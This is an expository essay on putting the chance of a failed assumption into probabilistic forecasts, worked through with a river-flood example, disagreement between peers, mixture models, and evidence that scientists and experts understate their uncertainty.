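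One objection is that people would have to give up almost all their opinions on controversial subjects. Elga replies that people seldom regard their opponents as equally reliable, because they think those opponents are also wrong about many related questions. If an opponent is wrong often enough, his disagreement should increase their confidence. In the river example, if a critic objected in 5% of the cases where the assumption failed and 20% of those where it held, an objection would lower the chance of a release from 4% to about 1%.

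This reply gives people an easy way to ignore criticism. Elga himself observes that people tend to share the views of those they count as peers. Forecasters who share a mistaken framework could therefore reassure one another and dismiss every outsider. They can guard against this by judging critics on forecasts whose outcomes are known, which is easier for floods than for the political and moral disputes Elga discusses.

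Equal weight is also hard to turn into a formula. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show that several of the most obvious Bayesian versions are untenable. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) points out that the result can depend on whether forecasters average their figures before or after they receive new evidence. Suppose one hydrologist puts the chance of a release at 4% and another, using the same data, puts it at 36%. If they average their figures to 20% and then receive news with a likelihood ratio of 6, they reach 60%. If the news comes first, they move to 20% and 77%, which average to 49%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 48% in either order, but it doesn't show that the two opinions deserve equal weight.

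Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that the original evidence still counts after people disagree about it. Suppose two people see the same evidence, which in fact supports a claim, and only one of them judges it correctly. Once they learn that they disagree, their total evidence also includes their two opposing opinions. If these cancel out, the original evidence still favours the claim, so the person who judged it correctly can keep her view. She does not need to think she is the better judge in general, since one of two equally good chess players can still win a particular game.

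This is plausible as a description of what the evidence supports, but it is hard to follow as advice because each person thinks they are the one who judged correctly. Kelly (2010) accepts that two people who disagree about which horse won a race should both suspend judgement until they have more evidence.

The likelihood-ratio test is compatible with both positions. It keeps the original evidence, the 4% from the operators' logs, in the calculation, which is why the answer is 20%. If releases happened half the time, the answer would be 60/70, or 86%. The critic's record determines how much the objection counts, whether or not he persuades the forecaster. The test can't settle a dispute about the 4% itself, because the calculation starts from that figure.

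A critic with extra information deserves more weight than an equally informed one. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who have the same prior probabilities and update correctly can't disagree once their opinions are common knowledge. As Kelly notes, this result covers people who would agree if they had the same evidence, so it doesn't apply to two hydrologists who have read the same data and drawn different conclusions.

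### New arguments without new facts

A challenge can be a reason to change a forecast even if the forecaster already knew every fact in it. Suppose a critic points out to a hydrologist that a reservoir has room for 3 million cubic metres of water, that the forecast rain will bring in 4 million, and that the rules require the operators to open the gates once the reservoir is full. She knew all three facts but had never put them together. She should now expect the operators to release water.

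Standard Bayesian updating has no place for this discovery, because it assumes that a forecaster already knows every logical consequence of what she believes. Garber discusses a famous example raised by the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity on the grounds that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If T is the theory and e the known anomaly, Bayes' rule gives

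P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e).

Since the anomaly e was already certain, P(e | T) and P(e) both equal 1, so e can't raise the probability of the theory T. Yet it clearly increased Einstein's confidence in the theory.

Garber's explanation is that Einstein already knew e when he first formulated his theory, but only later learned that the theory implied it. Garber proposes to treat such logical relations as things a person can be uncertain about and then learn. He thinks that not knowing the smallest prime number above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Philosophers still dispute how to formalize this. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that more general solutions published in 2015 are either unsound or under-motivated.

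A forecaster can still apply the likelihood-ratio test to the discovery of an argument. If no release were coming, she would hardly ever find that the rain exceeded the reservoir's spare capacity and that the rules required the operators to open the gates, so the ratio for that argument is very large. The ratio is much smaller for a loose argument built from several plausible worries, because a clever critic can construct one against almost any assumption, including a true one.

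### Counting the same doubt twice

If two reviewers have the same record as the second hydrologist and reach their objections independently, the chance of a release rises from 4% to 20% and then to 60%. If the second reviewer only repeats the first, the chance stays at 20%. In an intermediate case, a reviewer who has heard the first objection might object in 90% of the cases where the assumption fails and 60% of those where it holds. The second objection would then raise the chance from 20% to only 27%. Elga accepts that the opinions of 99 peers should swamp a person's own, but only if those peers judged the question independently.

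Double counting can also happen with a single critic. Kelly compares this to an insurer that charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly. If the insurer knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would have no further reason to consider his age. Similarly, if the second hydrologist objects only because the reservoir is nearly full, and the first has already allowed for that, the first may be counting the water level twice if she also adjusts for his objection. Kelly does not think this point is decisive, and Christensen cautions that another person's conclusion can still be a check on whether she interpreted the shared evidence correctly.

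Sometimes the starting probability already accounts for the doubt. The 4% came from logs that show the operators occasionally opening the gates, so a critic who says that they sometimes do this adds nothing new. If he says that they opened the gates this morning, he is reporting something the 4% does not include.

### Doubt that serves someone's interests

People may have reasons to object that are unrelated to whether the assumption is true. Suppose a company that sells flood barriers commissions ten independent reviews of the river forecast and publishes only one, an objection. Each reviewer has the same record as the second hydrologist. The chance that at least one of the ten objects is 65% if the assumption holds and almost 100% if it fails. The published objection therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. It raises the chance of a release from 4% to 6%, whereas an objection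 from a single reviewer chosen in advance would raise it to 20%.

The unpublished reviews could reverse the conclusion. If the other nine reviewers raised no objection, the ten reviews together would lower the chance of a release to about 0.02%. That figure depends heavily on the reviewers being independent, but the chance could still fall if they were not completely independent.

Interested parties can also suppress doubt. Kelly imagines a tyrant who kills everyone who disagrees with a view, and notes that the resulting consensus would be no evidence for it. The reservoir's owner might likewise punish employees who question the forecast. If none of them would dare to object, their silence leaves the chance of a release at 4%, whereas silence from the second hydrologist, who is free to object, lowers it to 1.8%.

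A motive to object does not make an argument wrong. If the barrier company's reviewer shows that the reservoir will overflow, the hydrologist can check the calculations herself, and it no longer matters who paid for them. Kelly likewise recommends weighing the arguments instead of counting the people who hold each view. A town council that can't assess the arguments has to rely more on how the objection reached it, and the most useful thing to ask the company is how many reviews it commissioned.

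## How is the chance of a failed assumption put into a forecast?

Suppose the hydrologist accepts her colleague's objection and now gives a 20% chance that the operators will release water from the reservoir. Her forecast of a 4.0 m peak, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, applies only if the gates stay shut. She needs another forecast for the case where they open, and a way to combine the two.

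### Combining the two forecasts

She judges that a release would give the peak a mean of 4.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.8 m. The spread is wide because she doesn't know how much water the operators would let out. Her mixture forecast is a weighted average of the two forecasts, and the weights are the chances of the two cases. The probability that the river passes any given height is therefore

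0.8 × (the probability with the gates shut) + 0.2 × (the probability with the gates open).

The chance that the river overtops the town's 5.0 m flood wall is 0.04% with the gates shut and about 27% with them open. The mixture gives 5.4%, or about 1 in 19, up from 1 in 2,300 before she allowed for a release. More than 99% of that chance comes from the release, so she would learn more by phoning the operators to ask about the gates than by improving her rainfall model. Even if she could predict the shut-gate peak perfectly, the chance would still be 5.3%.

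The mixture's mean is 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 4.1 m. Its variance has two sources: the peak varies around the mean of whichever case occurs, and the two means differ from each other. If a release has probability w, and the shut-gate and open-gate forecasts have means m₀ and m₁ and variances v₀ and v₁, the law of total variance gives

variance = [(1 − w)v₀ + w·v₁] + w(1 − w)(m₁ − m₀)².

The term in brackets is the within-model variance, here 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.20. The last term is the between-model variance, here 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04. The total variance is 0.24, so the standard deviation rises from 0.3 m to 0.49 m.

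The between-model variance is only a sixth of the total, but the choice of model matters at the flood wall, where the two river models give chances of 0.04% and 27%. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) interprets a small between-model term as a sign that it doesn't matter much which model is used for prediction, which may hold near the middle of the forecast. The release also adds more variance than the between-model term shows. It raises the total by 0.15, of which 0.11 comes from the width of the open-gate forecast.

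### Why a wider bell curve is not enough

The hydrologist might prefer to keep a single normal distribution and simply stretch it. If she gives it the mixture's mean and standard deviation, it still gives the wrong probabilities:

| Chance that the peak passes | Gates shut | Mixture | Normal curve with the mixture's mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 m | 2.3% | 11% | 15% |
| 5.0 m | 0.04% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
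| 6.0 m | about 1 in 80 billion | 0.6% | 0.005% |

The stretched curve overstates the chance of a moderately high river and understates the chance of a disaster. Its chance at 6.0 m is too low by a factor of more than 100. A different stretch would not solve the problem. If she keeps the centre at 4.0 m and doubles the standard deviation, the chance is roughly right at 5.0 m but only about a tenth of what it should be at 6.0 m. If she multiplies the standard deviation by 2.7 to match the mixture at 6.0 m, the chance at 5.0 m is nearly twice what it should be.

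Prediction intervals have the same problem. The stretched curve's 95% interval runs from 3.14 m to 5.06 m, while the mixture's runs from 3.33 m to 5.42 m. The mixture's interval is higher at both ends because a release can only add water. To calculate it, she has to find the height with 2.5% of the mixture's probability below it and the height with 2.5% above it, instead of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations. *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* (2026) does this for a model that averages over many possible sets of rules.

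Stretching the curve can give a reasonable probability for one extreme event and still be badly wrong about ordinary days. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of US share prices, fell by 22.6%. People often describe this as a 20-standard-deviation event, which would have a probability below 1 in 10⁸⁸ under a normal distribution. Multiplying the standard deviation by five would make such a fall a once-in-125-years event, but it would also imply that the index moves by more than 5% on over a third of all trading days. A mixture of many calm days and a few volatile ones can allow for the crash with much less error on ordinary days.

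### When the argument itself may be flawed

The hydrologist knew which assumption might fail. A forecaster can also allow for the chance that her argument contains a mistake she has not found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do this for risks that are very unlikely but would be catastrophic. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

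P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

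The same correction would hardly matter for a common event, because adding one in a million to a 10% risk makes no noticeable difference. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that doubt about an argument could as easily lower the probability as raise it. They agree that it could in general, but almost any estimate of P(X | not A) will be higher than one in a billion. Doubt about an argument for a near-certain forecast, such as 99.9999%, should usually lower it.

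To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In a forecast of whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory might be Newton's account of gravity. The model specifies the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, and which other planets to include. The calculations then derive a probability from the model. They prefer this to the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty, which leaves out arithmetical mistakes and failures of the background theory. If mistakes in the calculations are independent of the other two,

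P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct).

For example, probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.5% would leave a 1.6% chance of a flaw somewhere. The theory and model only have to be accurate enough to answer the question, so Newton's theory can be adequate for an asteroid even though it isn't exactly true.

Ord and colleagues give historical examples of all three kinds of failure. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin estimated from how the Earth loses heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay supplies more heat.

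These examples show that serious flaws happen, but not how often. To gauge the frequency, Ord and colleagues use several indirect measures. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

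The formula requires the chance of a flaw serious enough to invalidate the estimate, and none of these figures measures that. Most rounding errors are harmless, and a nurse on a busy ward works under different conditions from a physicist whose colleagues check every line. But most serious flaws never lead to a retraction. The evidence makes a one in a billion chance of a serious flaw very hard to believe, but it doesn't settle whether the true figure for a careful report is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

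### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the Large Hadron Collider, a machine at CERN that collides protons at very high energies. Before it started, some people feared it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth.

An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, had raised similar fears about "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis used the effects of natural cosmic rays to put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

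The safety case was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe. Observers exist only on planets that survived, so nobody could have observed anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so repairing the flaw gave no reason to think the collider dangerous.

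The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built the 2008 safety argument for the new collider in layers. They argued from several theories that small black holes would evaporate immediately. If those theories were wrong, black holes would have to lose their electric charge rapidly for those made in a collider to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless. Current physics makes such a rapid loss unlikely. If black holes did lose their charge that way, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake in one layer would not by itself make the conclusion wrong, but the protection is weaker if the layers share a mistaken theory, because they could then fail together.

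Ord and colleagues then calculated how low the remaining risk, P(X | not A) × P(not A), would have to be if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. Since a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and called for more analysis before the collider went ahead.

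Their conclusion depends heavily on P(X | not A), which they admit is the hardest part to estimate. A flaw in a safety argument is not itself evidence of danger. A physicist who thought planet-destroying collisions extremely unlikely before reading any safety report could reasonably put the figure far below 0.15%, but she would need to explain where her confidence came from.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

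The writer Scott Alexander made a similar point in 2010 by distinguishing confidence inside an argument from confidence outside it. The inside figure is the probability the argument produces, while the outside figure also allows for the argument being wrong. For example, an election model might give the incumbent a one in a billion chance of losing. If one such model in a hundred has a serious fault, and the incumbent has an even chance of losing whenever the model is faulty, the outside chance of losing is about 0.5%, which is five million times the inside figure.

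*Advancing Certainty*, an earlier blog post by the pseudonymous writer komponisto, argues that people take this kind of doubt too far. Someone who believes her model may be wrong needs reasons for that belief, as she would for any other. Past scientific errors are not reason enough, because later scientists can find out why they happened and avoid repeating them. Kelvin's error is weak evidence against a modern estimate of the Earth's age that accounts for radioactive heat.

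This is a good reason to check whether old failures still apply before using them, but a weaker reason to discount errors that nobody has diagnosed yet. Fixing known mistakes should lower the estimated chance of a flaw, but unknown flaws can remain. The people who relied on the Brookhaven argument had not known about its flaw.

Komponisto also criticises a popular test of extreme confidence, in which people ask themselves whether they could make a million equally confident statements and be wrong only once. The test leads people to imagine getting tired and careless, when they should be judging how strong the evidence is. The answer also depends on which statements count as equally confident. Someone with a calculator could probably identify the primes among the first thousand odd numbers with at most one mistake, but she might do much worse at judging a thousand criminal trials. Tiny probabilities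 are sometimes justified, such as the probability that a particular lottery ticket will win.

The lottery also shows what to assume when an argument fails. Suppose a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and its owner thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that she has miscalculated. If she assumed an even chance of winning in that case, she would put her overall chance at about one in two thousand, which is absurd. A commenter on *Advancing Certainty* explains that if a calculation is wrong, the person should go back to roughly what she believed without it. The owner already knew that very few tickets win. An even chance is a sensible fallback for a close election, but not for a lottery ticket or the end of the world.

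### Weighting models by their record

The hydrologist based her 20% on the operators' logs and a colleague's record, not on how well her two river models fit the data. Bayesian model averaging instead calculates the weights from the data, by applying Bayesian updating to the probability of each model, and then uses them to average the models' forecasts. The variance of the combined forecast again has within-model and between-model parts, however many models there are.

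The weights change as evidence arrives, and the between-model variance can help a forecaster choose what evidence to collect. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) averages several fast approximations to a slower model and uses this variance to choose where to sample next. New information is likely to be most useful for choosing between the approximations where they differ most.

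The weights can depend on choices that hardly affect the forecasts. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that is probably between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 is already almost flat over that range. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 barely changes the model's predictions, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 10, because the wider prior puts more of its probability on values that don't fit the data.

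A bigger problem is that the method divides belief only among the listed models. Statisticians call the case M-closed if the true model is on the list and M-open if it isn't. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out that conventional model averaging assumes the M-closed case, as does the usual software by default. Yao and colleagues note that when this assumption is false, the average eventually puts all its weight on the listed model closest to the truth.

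The forecaster who considered only rain rates of 60% and 30%, when the true rate was 50%, had this problem. After 200 days her averaged forecast would have been almost exactly 60%, and the between-model variance would have been close to zero, although both models were wrong.

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses weights so that the combined forecast scores best on observations left out when fitting the models. In the rain example, stacking gives the 60% model a weight of two-thirds and the 30% model one-third, so the combined forecast is 50%. The weights no longer represent the probability that either model is true. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies stacking to models written by a language model, since there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them.

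Stacking can only produce forecasts that are blends of the listed models. If the true rate of rain were 80% and no listed model gave more than 60%, stacking couldn't go above 60%. Models may also share a false assumption. *Model uncertainty*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of financial models that assumed economic stability before the crisis of 2007. Averaging any number of those models would have kept the assumption. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore recommends checking separately whether even the best listed model is adequate, for example by comparing the data it predicts with the actual data.

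### Possibilities nobody has listed

When a forecaster thinks of a new possibility, she can add it to her list of cases. Suppose the hydrologist realises that debris could block a bridge, and gives this a 1% chance. The probabilities of her other two cases fall from 80% and 20% to 79.2% and 19.8%, so shut gates are still four times as likely as open ones. If a blockage would certainly send the river over the wall, the chance of overtopping rises from 5.4% to 6.3%. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) explains that adding a model leaves the ratios between the old ones unchanged, and credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with calling this "extending the conversation".

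A forecaster may also suspect that something else could go wrong without knowing what, and she could reserve a small probability for it, often called a catch-all. The statisticians Lindley and George Barnard disagreed about this in a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2017). Lindley was content to give unlisted hypotheses some probability ε, since his probabilities for the listed ones would still hold, conditional on one of them being true. Barnard objected that ε could be almost anything and that it determines the absolute probability of every listed hypothesis. Another speaker, quoted in an extract from the same debate in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), thought a "something else" hypothesis was workable if one can honestly consider it rather improbable.

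Barnard's objection becomes more serious once data arrive. To update the probability of the catch-all, a forecaster would need to know how probable the data were under "something else". She can't calculate that, because an unspecified hypothesis makes no predictions. She can still use the data to compare two listed models, but not to work out how likely it is that both are wrong.

Leaving out the catch-all gives it a probability of zero, which is almost certainly wrong, so a rough estimate is useful even if it may seem invented. Ord and colleagues show this by applying their formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and people should take reports at face value. The one in a billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million, because the remaining 10% chance that the method is right dominates the result.

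A forecaster needs some reason to think that an unlisted failure would push the outcome in a particular direction before giving it weight. Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two worries cancel out.

A forecaster can avoid false precision by using bounds. If the hydrologist thinks the chance of an unlisted failure is at most 2%, the chance of overtopping the wall is between 5.2%, if such a failure would never cause a flood, and 7.2%, if it always would. At 6.0 m the bounds are 0.6% and 2.6%, so the same uncertainty about unlisted failures matters much more for an extreme flood.

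She can also use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single figure with a range or a set. A commenter on *Advancing Certainty* suggests upper and lower bounds because people reason unreliably. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, describe the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of one. In the river example, the colleague's short record left the chance of a release between 10% and 27%, which puts the chance of overtopping between 2.7% and 7.2%. If the town's threshold for closing the riverside road is 1%, it should close the road now. If the threshold is 5%, the range includes values on both sides of it, so the council needs better information or a rule for acting without it.

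The hydrologist could instead publish a 0.04% chance of overtopping with the gates shut and a 27% chance with them open, without saying how likely each scenario is. This shows why the gates matter and avoids using a disputed 20%. But residents still have to decide what to do, so they will judge for themselves how likely each scenario is, and some will ignore the worse one or treat the two as equally likely.

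She can help by calculating the chance of a release at which the decision changes. With a 1% threshold for closing the road, the council should act if that chance is above about 3.6%, so it does not have to agree on 20%, or even on the range from 10% to 27%. The chance estimated from the operators' logs alone, before anyone objected to the forecast, was already 4%.

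## How far have past forecasters understated their uncertainty?

The hydrologist had the operators' logs, but many forecasters have no record of how often their assumptions fail. They can still look at how often, and by how much, other people who stated their uncertainty were wrong. Physicists, psychologists and central banks have collected such records.

### Measurements that disagree

The error a scientist states for a measurement is, in effect, a forecast of how far the value will move when someone measures the same thing more accurately. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined old measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light, and found that the stated errors were consistently too small. They compared this result with laboratory studies in which 20–40% of the correct answers fell outside intervals that should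 have missed only 2%.

In 1941 the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 km/s, with a stated error of 4 km/s. The accepted value today is about 16 km/s higher, so he was off by about four times his stated error. Measurements from the preceding years had agreed closely, which made the low value look secure.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, studied a much larger record of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity, with stated errors u₁ and u₂, and calculated

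z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²),

which is the gap between them in units of their combined error. This test works even if nobody knows the true value. The last row of the table gives the results to expect if the errors are normal and the stated sizes are right.

| Measurements | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | Value of z that 95% of pairs stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
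| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

Scientists judged the typical size of their errors fairly well, but large errors were far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Multiplying every stated uncertainty by the same number doesn't correct for this. For the particle physicists, a multiplier of 1.4 would give the right share of pairs that differ by more than 2 of the originally stated standard deviations. But the expected share differing by more than 5 would then be only about 0.04%, and the actual share is more than fifty times as high.

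Bailey argues against several explanations for the heavy tails. If scientists understated every error by the same factor, the distribution of z would be wider but would still have the thin tails of a bell curve. Selective publication can't explain the tails either, since journals would have to reject millions of studies to produce one false result at five standard errors. Old, crude measurements don't explain them, because for most kinds of data the tails are just as heavy in results since 2000.

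He suggests that the tails come from the way scientists look for mistakes. They repeat a measurement under different conditions and investigate when the results disagree. A fault that affects every repetition equally can pass these checks, however large it is. Few checks are fully independent, because they share people, equipment and theory.

In several of his cases, a modelling assumption failed. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant 50 standard errors from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but false assumption about one component. At a US institute, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly for 35 years, which distorted several measurements of radioactive half-lives.

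Care makes large errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. When six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as mass and length, their results had much thinner tails, though Bailey still expects about one result in a thousand to be off by more than five standard errors. The same laboratories had heavy tails when they measured things like mercury in salmon, so a good record on one kind of problem is weak evidence about another.

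### People's 90% intervals

Psychologists test stated uncertainty by asking people for 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy's *Trouble With Overconfidence* reports that these intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time. If people's errors were normally distributed around zero, 50% coverage would mean that the true standard deviation was about 2.4 times the one their intervals implied.

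Experts can understate their uncertainty as much as novices do. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and university students about both the technology industry and the students' university. On the subject they knew best, people gave intervals that were centred closer to the truth but also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts' intervals contained the true value about as often as novices' did. The experts' intervals were still more useful because they were narrower.

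How far people understate their uncertainty depends heavily on how a researcher asks the question. In one experiment, people gave 80% intervals either directly or by separately naming a low number and a high number, each with a 10% chance that the answer lay beyond it. Mandelkern and a co-author report that the direct intervals contained the answer 39% of the time and the two-number intervals 57% of the time. If errors were normally distributed, the first group would need to multiply its standard deviation by about 2.5 to reach 80%, and the second by about 1.6.

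*The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues that people narrow their intervals to be informative. Someone who expects to arrive for dinner at about 5:30 would not say "between 5 and 8", even if they needed a range that wide to be 90% sure. A reader objects that this doesn't explain why people fail to widen an interval when asked specifically for 90%. People do seem to know that their intervals are too narrow, since they may give their own 90% intervals only a 50% chance of being right, but anyone who sees only the interval will still be misled.

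*Wide of the Mark* reports that people overstate their uncertainty when they estimate the likelihood of chance events with known odds, giving distributions that are too wide. Because the odds are given, these estimates can't go wrong through a false assumption about the world. This is one reason not to apply a correction derived from general-knowledge questions to every kind of forecast.

The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction would work consistently, because he thinks the problem is psychological. The difference between 2.5 and 1.6 supports him. A multiplier estimated from one group's answers could be badly wrong for another group asked the question in a different form.

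### Rules for widening a result

Some institutions widen results by a fixed rule. The Particle Data Group, which publishes *The Review of Particle Physics* (2026), averages measurements from laboratories around the world, giving more weight to those with smaller stated errors. It then checks whether they disagree more than those errors allow. For N measurements xᵢ with errors uᵢ and a weighted average x̄, the check uses

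χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / uᵢ²

S = √(χ² / (N − 1)).

If the stated errors are right, χ² (chi-squared) averages N − 1. *Systematic treatment of hypernuclear data and application to the hypertriton* (2022) explains that an S between 1 and 2 suggests that at least one laboratory understated its error, so the rule multiplies the error of the average by S. Physicists also call S the Birge ratio, after Raymond Birge. *Averaging Results with Theoretical Uncertainties* (2008) applies a similar method to two measurements when nobody can tell which is at fault.

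Suppose two laboratories measure a quantity as 10.0 and 10.5, each with a stated error of 0.1. The average is 10.25, with a combined error of 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. Each measurement is 2.5 stated errors from the average, so χ² is 2 × 2.5² = 12.5. Since N − 1 is 1, S is √12.5, or about 3.5. Multiplying the combined error by S increases it to 0.25, which is half the gap between the measurements. When the rule applies to two measurements with equal stated errors, the increased error depends only on the gap, so it would still be 0.25 if both laboratories had claimed an error of 0.01.

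Such disagreements are common. *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (2007) found that the group had enlarged the error by an average factor of 2.0 in half of the 64 tables with at least three measurements.

The rule can widen the error too little if the average includes many imprecise measurements. Suppose eight more laboratories measure the same quantity, each with a stated error of 5. Their results barely affect the average and can't show which of the first two laboratories is right. But they would typically lower S to 1.5 and the error to 0.11, because χ² would rise by only about 8, to 20.5, while N − 1 rises from 1 to 9. The hypernuclear study avoids this by leaving out any measurement with less than 2% of the total weight.

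Another limitation is that the rule leaves the average unchanged. *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (2020) criticises this as a decision "by fiat". If only one of the first two laboratories made a mistake, the true value is probably near 10.0 or near 10.5. A normal distribution centred on 10.25 peaks between these values, whereas a mixture forecast could have a peak at each.

The two most precise measurements of the mass of the charged kaon, a short-lived particle, conflict with each other. They are 493.696 and 493.636 MeV (a unit of particle mass). *Skeptical combination of experimental results using JAGS/rjags* (2020) notes that the team behind the lower value had multiplied its error by 1.52 because its results disagreed with one another. Without that adjustment, the weighted average of all the measurements is 493.666, with an error of 0.005. With it, the lower value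 counts for less and the average rises to about 493.68, a shift of more than twice that 0.005 error.

The adjustment may not have been necessary. The team's χ² was 2.31 times its expected value. With only three degrees of freedom (N − 1), correctly stated errors would produce a ratio at least that high about 7% of the time. The same ratio with 100 degrees of freedom would be strong evidence that the errors were understated.

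*Skeptical combination* instead gives each measurement its own unknown error multiplier and estimates all the multipliers together. Those for the two conflicting measurements are about 3, and the rest are close to 1. The resulting mass is 493.662 MeV with an error of 0.017 MeV, more than three times the unscaled error. The calculation requires a prior distribution for the multipliers, so it replaces a fixed rule with a judgement about how often laboratories understate their errors.

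Climate scientists have also used judgement to widen forecasts. In its Fifth Assessment Report (2013), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its models' projections of global temperature. This range would have a 90% chance of containing the outcome if the models captured all the uncertainty. To allow for uncertainties that the models left out, the panel called the range only "likely", which it defines as a chance of at least 66%. For a normal distribution, lowering the probability from 90% to 66% for the same range means multiplying the standard deviation by 1.7.

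The panel used other methods in its 2007 and 2021 reports. The 2007 report set the likely range for warming at 40% below to 60% above the models' average. The 2021 report combined the models with observations and other evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and gave "very likely" ranges, meaning ranges with at least a 90% chance of containing the actual warming. Nobody can yet check whether any of these ranges for the end of the century are wide enough, so the factor of 1.7 is the panel's judgement and not a measured correction like Bailey's.

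### How people respond to a challenge

An institution can apply a rule even if its staff don't want to, but people who have to decide for themselves often defend their forecasts. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) examined the forecasts of 284 experts on politics and economics. When their forecasts failed, many said that the outcome had nearly gone their way, that they were right but too early, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened.

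Any of these defences can be true. But Tetlock had also asked some experts in advance how likely various outcomes were if their own view was right, and how likely they were if a rival view was right. Together, the two answers give the likelihood ratio for each outcome. When events went against them, the experts changed their minds by less than their earlier answers required. Asking for those answers in advance makes it harder to explain away a failure.

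One well-known way to reduce overconfidence is to ask people why their answer might be wrong, a technique called "consider the opposite". *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) compared a version of this with a prompt to list missing information. The researchers asked 254 people eight general-knowledge questions, each with four possible answers. One group wrote down two reasons in favour of an answer they had rejected. Another wrote down two things they did not know that would help them choose. A third group received no prompt. Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

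| Prompt | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for another answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

People who argued for another answer did not become less confident, but they got more answers right, perhaps because some of them found a better answer. People who listed missing information became less confident. Both groups were still heavily overconfident, and the difference between their overconfidence scores could easily have been due to chance.

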